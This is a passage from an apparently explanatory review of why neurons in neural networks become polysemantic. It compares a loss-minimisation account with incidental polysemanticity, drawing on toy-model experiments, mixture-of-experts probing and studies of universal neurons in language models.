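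However, noise also breaks the tie. Suppose one feature is active and the hidden neurons have noise with variance σ². The reading of an absent feature on another neuron is only noise, and the ReLU removes the negative half, which leaves a mean squared error of σ²/2. An absent feature on the opposite side of the *active* neuron has a reading of about −1, so moderate noise cannot push it above zero. Each shared pair thus avoids an error of σ²/2 on each of its two inputs, or 0.005 if σ is 0.1. This makes sharing slightly better than not sharing in a model without biases. Initial weights may still decide most of the outcome, but the loss is exactly the same with and without sharing only in the version with the penalty.

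### What happens when features occur together

A reader of the online report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If two features share a neuron with weights 1 and −1, they cancel out when both are present at strength 1. Both outputs are then 0 instead of 1, which gives a squared error of 2, compared with 0 on separate neurons. Any such inputs break the tie in favour of separate neurons. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall significantly if features were switched on independently, and probably to zero if they were frequent enough and training lasted long enough.

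Lecomte agreed that the result is sensitive to this assumption but thought it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the largest initial weight to win in most cases anyway. He also said this would be good to test, and the reader accepted the reply as a plausible hypothesis.

The strength of this reply depends on the activation probability. If 256 features occur independently with *p* = 0.01 and 64 neurons are each shared by two features, at least one shared pair cancels out in about 0.6% of inputs. At *p* = 0.1, this happens in about 47% of inputs, and it is hard to see how training could leave errors that common uncorrected.

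A broken tie does not guarantee that training separates the features, though. Suppose two features already share a neuron, 1% of the inputs with the second feature also contain the first, and λ is 0.01. To separate them, gradient descent has to turn the second feature's arrow away from the shared neuron towards an idle one. After a turn of θ degrees, the squared error on joint inputs is 2cos²θ, which hardly changes at first. The penalty for the second feature alone is λ(cos θ + sin θ), which rises immediately. Averaged over the inputs that contain the second feature, the two together are:

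- 0.030 with the arrow on the shared neuron
- 0.031 after a turn of 10 degrees
- 0.010 after a turn of 90 degrees, with the arrow on its own neuron

Separate neurons are three times better, but the first small steps towards them make things worse, so longer training alone would not help, contrary to the reader's prediction. To prevent a collision, co-occurrence would have to act earlier, while both features still have weight on several neurons. At that stage, joint inputs work against arrows that point in opposite directions, because each feature then lowers the other's reading. Whether this effect is enough depends on its strength compared with the penalty and on how large a lead the strongest neuron has. The calculation supports Lecomte's expectation only for sharing that has already formed.

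No experiment seems to have varied co-occurrence in this model, so neither prediction has been tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from Dorrell and colleagues, who found that neurons became more mixed when the data lacked inputs in which both variables took extreme values. This supports the objection's basic idea that joint occurrences favour separate neurons, although the mixing they studied saves energy and does not depend on chance.

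Frequent co-occurrence can also have the opposite effect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders merge features because they often occur together. It analyses autoencoders that must keep reconstruction error low while limiting how much information their activations carry. In this setting, merging depends on the probability that both features are present, so two very common features can be merged even if they are independent.

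The L1 penalty has a similar effect in Lecomte and colleagues' model. If two features always occur together at strength 1, a single neuron with a weight of 0.71 for each restores them exactly, with a total activation of 1.41 instead of 2. The penalty then favours sharing, but with equal signs instead of opposite ones. If each feature also appears alone, the shared neuron outputs 0.5 for both in those cases, so the advantage disappears unless they nearly always occur together. Such features are also related to each other. The reader's prediction that more co-occurrence means less sharing is therefore reasonable for independent, moderately common features, but doubtful for features that usually occur together.

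### Does the result depend on the L1 penalty?

The same reader asked why the penalty was necessary. Benign collisions don't raise the loss with or without it, so without it one might expect even more mixing, with every neuron responding to many features. Lecomte agreed that every neuron would then have nonzero weights for every feature. But the hidden layer would have no privileged basis, so it would make more sense to ask about the angles between arrows, which would only have to be at least 90 degrees, than about single neurons. The penalty makes it meaningful to ask which features a neuron represents.

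This shows that sharing is possible, but not that it happens this way in realistic networks. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that L1 penalties on activations are not very common and are not the main reason why neuron axes are special in modern networks. It leaves open whether activation functions or normalisation lead to the same competition between neurons. In principle, the argument needs only some influence that concentrates each feature on one neuron and lets the neuron that starts ahead win.

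The only direct comparison of penalties is informal and gives weak evidence. *Motivation*, a post on Stanley Ngugi's website, describes small networks with 8 features and 12 neurons in each hidden layer, trained with either an L1 or an L2 penalty on the weights. The post used a sparse autoencoder to extract directions from each network, then measured how much these directions overlapped, weighting important features more heavily. The overlap was 18% lower with the L2 penalty, but those networks also used a GeLU instead of the ReLU used in the L1 networks. Between the two configurations that differed only in the penalty, the overlap was about 8% lower with L2.

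The sign of the difference fits the idea that L1 penalties encourage incidental sharing. But the score measures overlap between directions that a second network found, so it is weak evidence of how many features each neuron represents. The penalty also applied to weights throughout a multi-layer network, not to the activations of one layer. The features came in groups whose members often occurred together, and the post did not vary how often, so the experiment cannot settle the question of co-occurrence either.

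A more basic limit is that the result depends on the hidden layer being linear. Benign collisions require one feature to make the neuron's activation positive and the other to make it negative. A neuron with its own ReLU has no negative activations, so a feature with a weight of −1 would leave its activation at zero. Two features could then share the neuron only if their weights had the same sign, and in this model such collisions are malign. The count *n*²/4*m* therefore does not apply to these neurons. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that sharing might still be harmless there if the two features never occur in the same context and other neurons indicate which context applies. For example, a neuron might respond to one thing in pictures of animals and another in pictures of streets.

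## Does training reach the lowest loss, and does the route matter?

In the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, shared and separate neurons gave exactly the same lowest loss, so the outcome could depend on the random initial weights. Most networks have no exact tie, and for them the loss account depends on its fourth premise, that training gets close to the lowest loss. Toy models are useful for testing this premise because researchers can compare trained networks with the best known solution. In small networks, training often misses that solution. Even networks with practically the same loss can have very different neurons.

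### Small networks often miss the best solution

Some of the tidiest results in *Toy Models of Superposition* come from selected training runs. For a model with ten features and five hidden ReLU neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each one they showed and picked the one with the lowest loss. The winners changed with the activation probability *p*:

- At *p* of about 0.5 or more, each neuron represented one feature, and the network dropped the other five.
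- Between about 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons were monosemantic, and the other two represented three features between them.
- Between 0.05 and 0.08, all five neurons were polysemantic and represented eight features.
- At 0.04 or less, each feature activated its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so all ten features fitted, and each neuron responded to four of them.

Elhage and colleagues report that typical runs were often similar to the best one, but picking the best made the structure clearer. Pictures of the best run are therefore good evidence of what a network with very low loss looks like, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary training run produces.

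An experiment with five features and two dimensions shows that training can miss the lowest loss. When all the features are equally rare (*p* = 0.05), the arrangement with the lowest loss is a pentagon. If one feature becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switches to two pairs of opposite arrows, and the network drops the rare feature. Gradient descent has trouble moving between the two arrangements, so some runs end in the wrong one. Elhage and colleagues plotted the losses of these failed runs as well as the successful ones. Each arrangement had its own loss curve, and the curves crossed where the best arrangement changed. They also found two hidden dimensions much harder to optimise than three.

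This kind of failure weakens the loss account only slightly. The pentagon fits five features into two dimensions and the pairs fit four, so a network that gets stuck in either arrangement still has superposition. The route training takes affects how many features share the two dimensions and in what pattern.

Training can sometimes reach the same arrangement of features by different routes. In a model with six features and three dimensions, the features came in two groups of three, and those in the same group tended to occur together. Training took one of a few paths, most of which seemed to lead to an octahedron in which each feature lies opposite one from the other group. The loss fell in distinct stages, each with a change in how the features were arranged.

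### Why training can stay at a worse solution

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied these stages in a model with six features and two dimensions. Each input contains exactly one feature, so they could derive a formula for the loss. They used it to find *critical points*, which are settings of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero and gradient descent does not move the weights. At many of these points, some features' arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon and the remaining arrows are at or near zero.

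| Arrangement | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature dropped | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, with the sixth feature's average as a constant guess | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The *local learning coefficient* measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss that low. For these arrangements, it is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights raises the loss. The network has 18 adjustable numbers: two coordinates for each of the six arrows, and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so 17 directions raise it for the hexagon, and the coefficient is 8.5. In the simple pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and the sixth bias can also vary without changing the loss, as long as the arrow stays short and the bias negative. That leaves 14 directions and a coefficient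 of 7. The pentagon therefore takes up more of the space of possible weights than the hexagon.

Chen and colleagues calculated when this extra room outweighs a higher loss. They used Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of training a single network. The probability of the region around a critical point depends on its *free energy*,

*F* ≈ *NL* + *ν* log *N* + *c*

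where *N* is the number of training examples, *L* is the loss, *ν* is the local learning coefficient and *c* is roughly constant. A lower free energy means a higher probability. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples multiplies the first term by ten but the second only by 1.5. With few examples, the roomier pentagon can therefore be more probable despite its higher loss, while with many examples the hexagon wins. The formula predicts a switch at about 600 examples. When the researchers drew samples from the actual distribution, the switch came between 600 and 700.

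Gradient descent follows a single path through the weights, so it need not behave the same way. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples. Some networks started near square arrangements, and 400 others started at random samples from the Bayesian distribution for 100 examples. The loss stayed for long periods at values that matched the critical points, then dropped suddenly as the estimated learning coefficient rose. One sequence went from a square to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with the constant guess.

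They never observed a network moving from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the move would have lowered the loss by 30% and the hexagon is also the more probable arrangement in Bayesian learning with 1,000 examples. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one training step. They also propose that every jump during training has a Bayesian counterpart, but their analysis was inconclusive for two of the jumps they saw. Since they never saw the move to the hexagon, one cannot assume that every Bayesian jump also happens in training.

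A network that stays at the pentagon has a loss 43% higher than the hexagon's, which counts against the premise that training gets close to the lowest loss. But it also shares less than it would at the lowest loss, since the pentagon stores five features in two dimensions and the hexagon stores six, so this result does not provide another reason for sharing.

### Larger networks come closer

Training seems to do better in larger networks, at least in how many features it represents. In the experiment with 10,000 equally frequent features, Guo and colleagues predicted this number from the loss alone. They assumed that the represented features have arrows of equal length with small, roughly random overlaps, and that all other arrows have length zero. For each width, they calculated the loss for different numbers of represented features and chose the number with the lowest loss. The trained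 networks closely matched the predicted number of features and the predicted loss.

The calculation also shows how wide a layer must be for it to be worth representing every feature. This threshold is on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of features and *k* is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features with 50 active, it is about 265 dimensions, give or take a constant factor. Below the threshold, the loss comes mainly from dropped features and hardly depends on the width. Well above it, the loss comes from interference and falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

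The number of represented features grows smoothly with the width, which may partly explain why training succeeds here. Representing one more feature out of thousands is a small change, while turning a pentagon into a hexagon means rearranging every arrow.

These results support the view that minimising loss explains how much superposition a layer has. They don't prove that training found the true optimum, because Guo and colleagues minimised the loss only over their idealised arrangements. In wide layers, the trained networks had a slightly lower loss than predicted, which the researchers attribute to the finite size of the model. Because the hidden layer is linear, the results don't show what individual neurons represent.

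### The same loss with different neurons

The most direct test for individual neurons is *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, by Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger. They used 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed these features into 64 numbers. From these numbers, the network had to recover the strengths of all 512 features using a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons. The inputs were already in superposition, but the layer had twice as many neurons as features.

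The researchers activated one feature at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. They then trained networks with different learning rates, which set the step size in gradient descent. The losses were practically the same, but with low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. With the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic.

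Monosemantic neurons also had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic ones had positive biases. The inputs are mixed, so a weak signal for one feature is probably interference from others. A negative bias helps by keeping the neuron from responding to it.

Jermyn and colleagues used this difference to steer training. They started all the biases near −1. The typical input to a neuron is only about 1/8, so no neuron activates, all the slopes are zero and training cannot start. They therefore shrank the biases toward zero a little at each step until neurons began to activate. They stopped the shrinking for the second half of training so that the networks finished by minimising the ordinary loss. The networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate and had about the same loss as before. The starting value mattered little as long as it was below about −√*p*, which is −1/8 here.

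The starting biases and the learning rate aren't part of the loss. The networks had the same task, architecture and final training objective, so a difference in that objective cannot explain why some had mostly clean neurons and others mostly mixed ones. As in the comparison between Adam and plain gradient descent, the difference came from the route training took. This counts against the loss account as an explanation of how training produces polysemantic neurons, and against inferring a particular kind of neuron from a low loss.

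It is a smaller problem for the claim that sharing pays when neurons are scarce, since these networks had neurons to spare. The researchers also varied the number of neurons and compared networks with ordinary and negative starting biases:

| Number of neurons | Loss with negative starting biases |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

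The last two rows fit the loss account. Making more neurons monosemantic raises the loss slightly when there are fewer neurons than features, and doesn't raise it when there are more. Jermyn and colleagues also conclude, though they describe the view as weakly held, that polysemanticity makes up for having too few neurons for the task. The first row fits less well, because the shortage is greatest there and yet monosemantic neurons don't seem to raise the loss. Networks this small may recover so few of the features that the type of neuron hardly affects the loss.

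Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons. There were always 65 with 64 inputs, 33 with 32 inputs, and about 130 with 128 inputs. Together, these neurons raise each feature's output slightly in proportion to its strength, which corrects for the monosemantic neurons' failure to respond to weak signals. This is a linear operation on the inputs, so it needs only about as many neurons as there are inputs. The polysemantic neurons help lower the loss by providing a shared correction for all features, rather than by storing several unrelated features to save space.

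The method was less reliable on a harder task, in which networks with 2,048 neurons, four for every feature, had to recover the features' absolute values. Several networks remained largely polysemantic despite the negative starting biases, so the researchers had to shrink the biases more slowly or use a higher learning rate. On this task, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. The polysemantic networks had apparently become stuck at worse solutions, so their mixed neurons came from a failure to minimise the loss.

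Jermyn and colleagues weakly suspect that no path of equal loss connects the different solutions, because otherwise they would expect the neurons to keep changing after the loss levels off. They also do not understand how their most polysemantic networks solve the task, so they cannot say whether the mixing of concepts in those networks has a function of its own.

### Changing the penalty changes the objective

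An L1 penalty on the activations also produced monosemantic neurons in this model. The best networks trained with the penalty were about as monosemantic as those with negative starting biases, but their task loss was somewhat higher. Unlike a change to the starting biases, the penalty changes the training objective, so monosemantic neurons may simply be what minimises the new objective. The penalty result is therefore a counterexample only to the version of the loss account in which task loss alone explains the neurons.

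The same distinction applies to weight decay. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used it to control how many features a toy model represents in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained networks with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, with weight decay settings from −1 to 1. A positive setting shrinks the weights, while a negative one, as they define it, pulls the length of the arrow representing each feature towards 1, which keeps features from disappearing. The networks represented almost all the features with strongly negative settings, but only about as many as there were dimensions with large positive settings.

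Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower task loss. Liu and colleagues examined this in larger networks with 10,240 features, using settings of −1 and 0.1. At −1, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width for three quite different distributions of feature frequencies. At 0.1, the loss came mostly from features the network had dropped, so how fast it fell depended on how common those features were.

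These results support the premise that sharing dimensions is better for the task than dropping features. They also show that the task loss does not determine the amount of sharing when weight decay opposes it. They leave open how much sharing there would be at zero weight decay. The ten weight decay settings in the smaller experiment were evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and so skipped zero.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models from four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and studied the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token. Each token's row in this matrix serves as its arrow. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/*m*, where *m* is the width of the model. They also fitted the width-dependent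 part of the loss as a power of 1/*m* and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's value of 1.

The overlaps are weak evidence that minimising loss causes superposition. The matrix has a row for every token by design, and tens of thousands of rows cannot all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. The match in how the loss falls is more informative, but it concerns how superposition affects the loss. Liu and colleagues say they did not study why language models have strong superposition. They note that these models don't need negative weight decay to develop it, and suggest that the loss function for predicting tokens may encourage it. The measurements also describe overlaps between tokens across a whole layer, so they do not show how many features a neuron represents.

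### Sharing and the speed of training

The route could also matter if shared dimensions made training faster. A network that stops before it reaches the lowest loss might then have more sharing than the optimum requires. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on speed. It compares two versions of a network that learns to scale each of 1,024 features by a fixed amount. In one version every feature has its own dimension, while in the other a random matrix first compresses the features into fewer dimensions.

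Suppose the frequency of the *i*th feature is proportional to 1/*i*ᵃ and the amount by which the network has to scale it is 1/*i*ᵇ. Without compression, the loss in the middle of training falls as 1/*t*^α, where *t* is the training time and

α = (*a* + 2*b* − 1)/*a*

Without compression, α is only about 0.09 for *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0. With compression, it was about 1 for every combination tested. If these trends continued, cutting the loss to a tenth would take ten times as long with compression and about 10¹¹ times as long without it.

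Networks without compression learn features one after another, from the most frequent to the rarest, and take a very long time to learn the rare ones. Compression mixes the features, so each training step changes the outputs for many of them at once and the network learns them in parallel. But compression also limits how low the loss can eventually go, because the network has fewer dimensions. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because only the compressed networks have biases and a ReLU at the output, and the researchers report that α reaches 1 only when the network has both.

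This experiment cannot show that faster learning *causes* networks to share dimensions between features. The random matrix is fixed throughout training, so the features share dimensions from the start and gradient descent cannot separate them. To test the idea, researchers would need networks with enough dimensions for every feature and a compression matrix that training can change. They could then check whether features begin to overlap while the loss is still falling.

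## What do trained vision and language models show?

In a toy model, researchers choose the features and can check which neurons represent them. Nobody has a full list of the features in a network trained on photographs or text. Researchers can still test the loss-minimisation explanation on these networks wherever its predictions differ from those of incidental polysemanticity.

### Where the accounts differ

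| Question | Loss account | Incidental polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to sharing as a network gets more neurons? | It stops once there are enough for every useful feature | It declines gradually, and some remains even with ample neurons |
| Which features have neurons of their own? | Mostly frequent and important ones | Any, whatever their importance |
| Does preventing sharing raise the loss? | Yes | No, as long as idle neurons are available |
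| Do the same features share a neuron if training starts from different weights? | Only if the loss favours certain pairs | No |

Both accounts predict less sharing in networks with more neurons, so a decline by itself favours neither. Lecomte and colleagues' collision count implies that doubling the number of neurons halves the number of shared ones, whereas the loss account predicts that sharing ends once the network has enough neurons for its features. Even if the loss account is right, sharing may not decline, because a larger network can use its extra neurons for features that a smaller one leaves out.

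Feature importance distinguishes the accounts better. In the capacity model, the most valuable features each get a full dimension, whereas random initial weights are unrelated to a feature's value. But this prediction doesn't always hold, since even very important features had to share dimensions in the ReLU storage model with six features and three dimensions.

Testing the last prediction requires several networks trained from different *random seeds*, the numbers that set the initial weights. If all features were interchangeable, the loss account would also leave the pairing to chance, so pairs that change from seed to seed fit both accounts. Recurring pairs would be more informative. With 256 features and 512 neurons, chance produces about 32 shared neurons, but there are 32,640 possible pairs of features, so two networks would have only about 0.03 pairs in common on average. Even two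 or three common pairs would be strong evidence that the data or the training objective had favoured them.

### Phrases share neurons, while contexts seem to have their own

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, *sparse probing*, trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most *k* neurons. If the classifier does well with *k* = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature.

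One experiment used 21 compound phrases, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. The researchers searched for neurons that activate for the whole phrase but not when either word appears in another combination. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, they also activated for a wide range of unrelated phrases. The 20 inputs that activated one of these neurons most strongly showed little of this variety.

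The model can still recognise "social security" by combining such neurons. Three neurons in one layer all respond to the phrase, and each also responds to a different set of other things. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

Only one two-token phrase can end at any position in a text, so two are never present at once, which is the most favourable case for sharing a neuron. There are also far more of these phrases than neurons. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, while the smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons. The loss account therefore fits these neurons well. But Lecomte and colleagues also assumed that features never occur together, so the sharing could still have arisen by chance.

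Gurnee and colleagues expected features that describe a whole context, such as "this text is in French", to have their own neurons. They found neurons that activated almost only in French text, in US patent documents or in code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron responded to the word "return", which many programming languages use, only when it appeared in Go code. Setting a context neuron to zero made the model considerably worse in that context and hardly affected its performance in other contexts.

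The contrast between phrases and contexts supports the prediction about importance, since a context feature affects nearly every token in a document and a phrase affects very few. Random initial weights alone would not produce this contrast. However, several contexts can also apply at once, as in a patent written in French, so sharing a neuron between them would increase the loss more. The researchers suggested both reasons but did not separate their effects. They also chose contexts because they expected to find neurons dedicated to single contexts. A stronger test would measure the frequency and importance of many features and check whether these predict which features share neurons.

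Proving that a neuron has only one meaning is also very hard. The French neuron activates for French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't activate in code comments. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers reached an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations in ordinary text. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score. Headings are related to titles, but the same test could miss a rare feature that is unrelated.

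### Do larger models share less?

The largest Pythia model has about 524,000 neurons, more than 40 times as many as the smallest. On average, features were concentrated in fewer neurons in the larger models. Features for programming languages and facts about people followed this trend, but those for parts of speech and compound phrases hardly changed, and some of the simplest features of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

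Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models sometimes split a feature. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in internet posts. No single neuron in the larger model then detects capitals in general, so a probe limited to one neuron (*k* = 1) does worse, even if each neuron has a clearer meaning.

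Sparse probing measures how many neurons one needs to detect a feature, not how many features a neuron responds to, so it doesn't measure polysemanticity directly. A probe can score low on neurons that respond to only one feature, as with the capitals, and high on neurons that respond to several, as with the compound phrases. The results on scale are compatible with the loss account, but they don't show that adding neurons reduces polysemanticity.

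Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. One possible reason is that a larger model has several neurons that do similar work. If so, it does not use all its additional neurons to separate features that share a neuron in a smaller one.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A *mixture-of-experts* model divides the neurons of a layer into groups called experts, and a small network called the router selects a few experts for each token. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in such models because the unselected experts need no computation.

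We can also use these models to distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose a network has 256 features and 512 neurons, and chance collisions cause about 32 of those neurons to be shared. If we divide the network into four experts with 64 features and 128 neurons each, chance produces about eight shared neurons per expert, or 32 in total. Chance therefore predicts no change, as long as each feature belongs to one expert. This estimate is rough because it comes from a model with linear neurons, but a clear decline in sharing at the same total size would be hard to attribute to chance collisions.

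Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the expectation in a toy model. Their networks had to store and restore 100 features using 20 hidden dimensions. One network was *dense*, meaning that it used all its dimensions for every input. The others divided the dimensions among experts:

- 4 experts with five dimensions each, of which one was active at a time
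- 10 experts with two dimensions each, of which two were active
- 20 experts with one dimension each, of which five were active

As expected, the dense network represented the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose. However, Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, not that features line up with neurons. Their hidden layers are linear, so one could rotate each expert's neurons without changing its output, except in the network with one dimension per expert.

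The dense network also had the lowest loss, which is consistent with sharing being useful, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing because the dense network had 20 dimensions available for every input and the others had only four or five. As the number of experts rose, the loss came close to the dense network's even though there was less superposition. A network with a different architecture can therefore share less and perform almost as well.

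Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 existing language models. They used sparse probes, which try to detect a concept from a limited number of neurons, to test for 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and elements of the typesetting language LaTeX. For each concept and each number of neurons from 1 to 64, they trained probes on every layer and every expert and kept the best result. Probes scored higher on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones throughout, and the difference was largest for single neurons. Scores also tended to be higher for models that activated a smaller share of their experts. For example, probes scored lower on Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, than on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

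The most useful comparison is between two OLMo models with about 7 billion parameters each. One is dense, while the other uses only about 1 billion parameters per token. The second scored higher, so the total number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. Chance collisions don't explain it either, by the reasoning about experts.

The measurements may exaggerate the difference, though. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If half of all French text goes to one expert, a neuron there can get a perfect score for "French" without receiving the other half. The router can also send an expert mostly tokens that contain the concept. If 90% of them do, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95. As with the Pythia models, a single neuron that detects a concept may also respond to others. The researchers don't claim that the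 neurons are entirely monosemantic, and they could not test the largest mixture-of-experts models.

In the extreme case of the argument about computation, each expert is a single neuron. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built language models of this kind. With the same amount of training computation, they predicted text better than dense models and were competitive with ordinary mixtures of experts. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the parameters in the expert layers were active for each token. This supports the premise that rarely used neurons are worth having when inactive ones use little computation, but the study compared the models' performance, not how many features each neuron represents.

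### What does preventing sharing cost?

An early attempt to discourage sharing in language models came from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with much larger fractions for larger numbers. Each neuron's input is then multiplied by its fraction. If one neuron receives 4 and three others receive 0, the output is still roughly (4, 0, 0, 0). If all four receive 1, each output shrinks to 1/4. So a feature on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over many neurons becomes weak.

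"Softmax Linear Units" (2022) tested a new activation function in language models, intended to discourage them from packing several concepts into one neuron. In a blinded experiment, the function raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear interpretation from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, the function also made the models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. We would expect this drop in performance if minimising loss explains the packing and the function reduces useful sharing of neurons.

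The researchers then added a normalisation step after the function, which removed the loss in performance and preserved most of the gain in interpretability. They now think this step partly allows superposition to return. Normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so it can make weak patterns spread over many neurons strong again. It also cancels the denominator of the softmax, so the full model computes the same thing as one with the activation function *x*·exp(*x*). The researchers examined neurons before the normalisation, where the weak patterns are easy to overlook.

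Elhage and colleagues called these results moderate evidence for superposition over other explanations, including the possibility that features don't line up with individual neurons simply by chance. The evidence is only moderate because the new function also changed the size of the activations. They had originally added the normalisation to correct this and make training easier, and the normalisation may explain part of the improvement.

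Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The researchers also kept only about a quarter of the activations. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

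To measure the effect, they chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models with a similar loss on the training data. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.

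For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduced both the loss and the size of the circuits. These results fit the idea that giving each concept its own neuron raises the loss more when the model has fewer neurons.

But besides preventing sharing, the restriction makes it harder to compute any feature that depends on many inputs, so some of the increase in loss could occur even if no neuron had ever been shared. Similarly, a wider model has more places to put the same number of weights, which could lower the loss for reasons unrelated to sharing. Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits, not the number of features per neuron, and found that only some of the neurons and other units in their circuits had exactly one meaning across all the training data.

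Single connections between polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), provides some evidence that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense ones.

All these methods change a language model's architecture or training procedure, which may itself raise the loss. The increase they cause is therefore an upper limit on the increase due to removing sharing, and may be far above it. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, changing the initial biases produced monosemantic neurons with almost no increase in loss when there were enough neurons.

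### Do other seeds produce the same neurons?

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared language models with the same architecture and training data but five different random seeds. They ran each model on 100 million tokens. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They subtracted the correlation they got after randomly rotating the other model's neurons, and counted a neuron as *universal* if the average difference was above 0.5.

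Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (about 1.3%) passed the threshold, compared with about 4% in GPT2-small. The threshold is arbitrary, as the researchers point out, but most neurons clearly had no close counterpart in the other models.

The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, others to a comma just before the current token, and others to medical texts. Their activations were mostly low and occasionally very high, as expected of a neuron that detects a single rare feature. The activations of other neurons were distributed roughly in a bell curve, which is more typical of a mixture of many features.

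The same neurons appear in all five models despite their different seeds, so the shared data, architecture and training objective must make these neurons likely to form. A follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% of them remain universal at the next stage. Removing them raised the loss significantly. These results support the view that some important features reliably get neurons of their own.

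The other 95–99% of neurons are less informative. They may combine the same features in different ways, which both accounts allow, or the models may have learned different features or split the same ones differently. Because the test compares whole neurons, it can't show whether two particular features share a neuron more often than chance would predict. The pairing of dogs and cars in InceptionV1 leaves the same question open, since one network can't show whether another seed would pair dogs with something else.

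Gurnee and colleagues also found many universal neurons that seemed to be duplicates, including 105 that respond to the beginning of a text. If neurons are scarce, it is strange for a model to use so many for one feature. One explanation the researchers considered is that spreading a computation over several neurons reduces the weight decay penalty. They also considered that some duplicates may be left over from early training, and that several noisy detectors can be more accurate together than one.

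Alternatively, the neurons may share one common feature while each also represents different rare ones. They would then look like duplicates without being redundant, which fits the loss account. Few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which the researchers took as support for either this explanation or the one about noisy detectors.

A neuron's weights and bias alone don't show whether it represents several features. In the Pythia models, the researchers took large input weights and strongly negative biases as signs of superposition, and found them mostly in the first quarter of the layers. In the later study, universal neurons also had large weights and strongly negative biases, though they seem closer to representing a single feature. A negative bias can help a neuron ignore interference whether it represents one feature or several.

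### How many features does a real model have?

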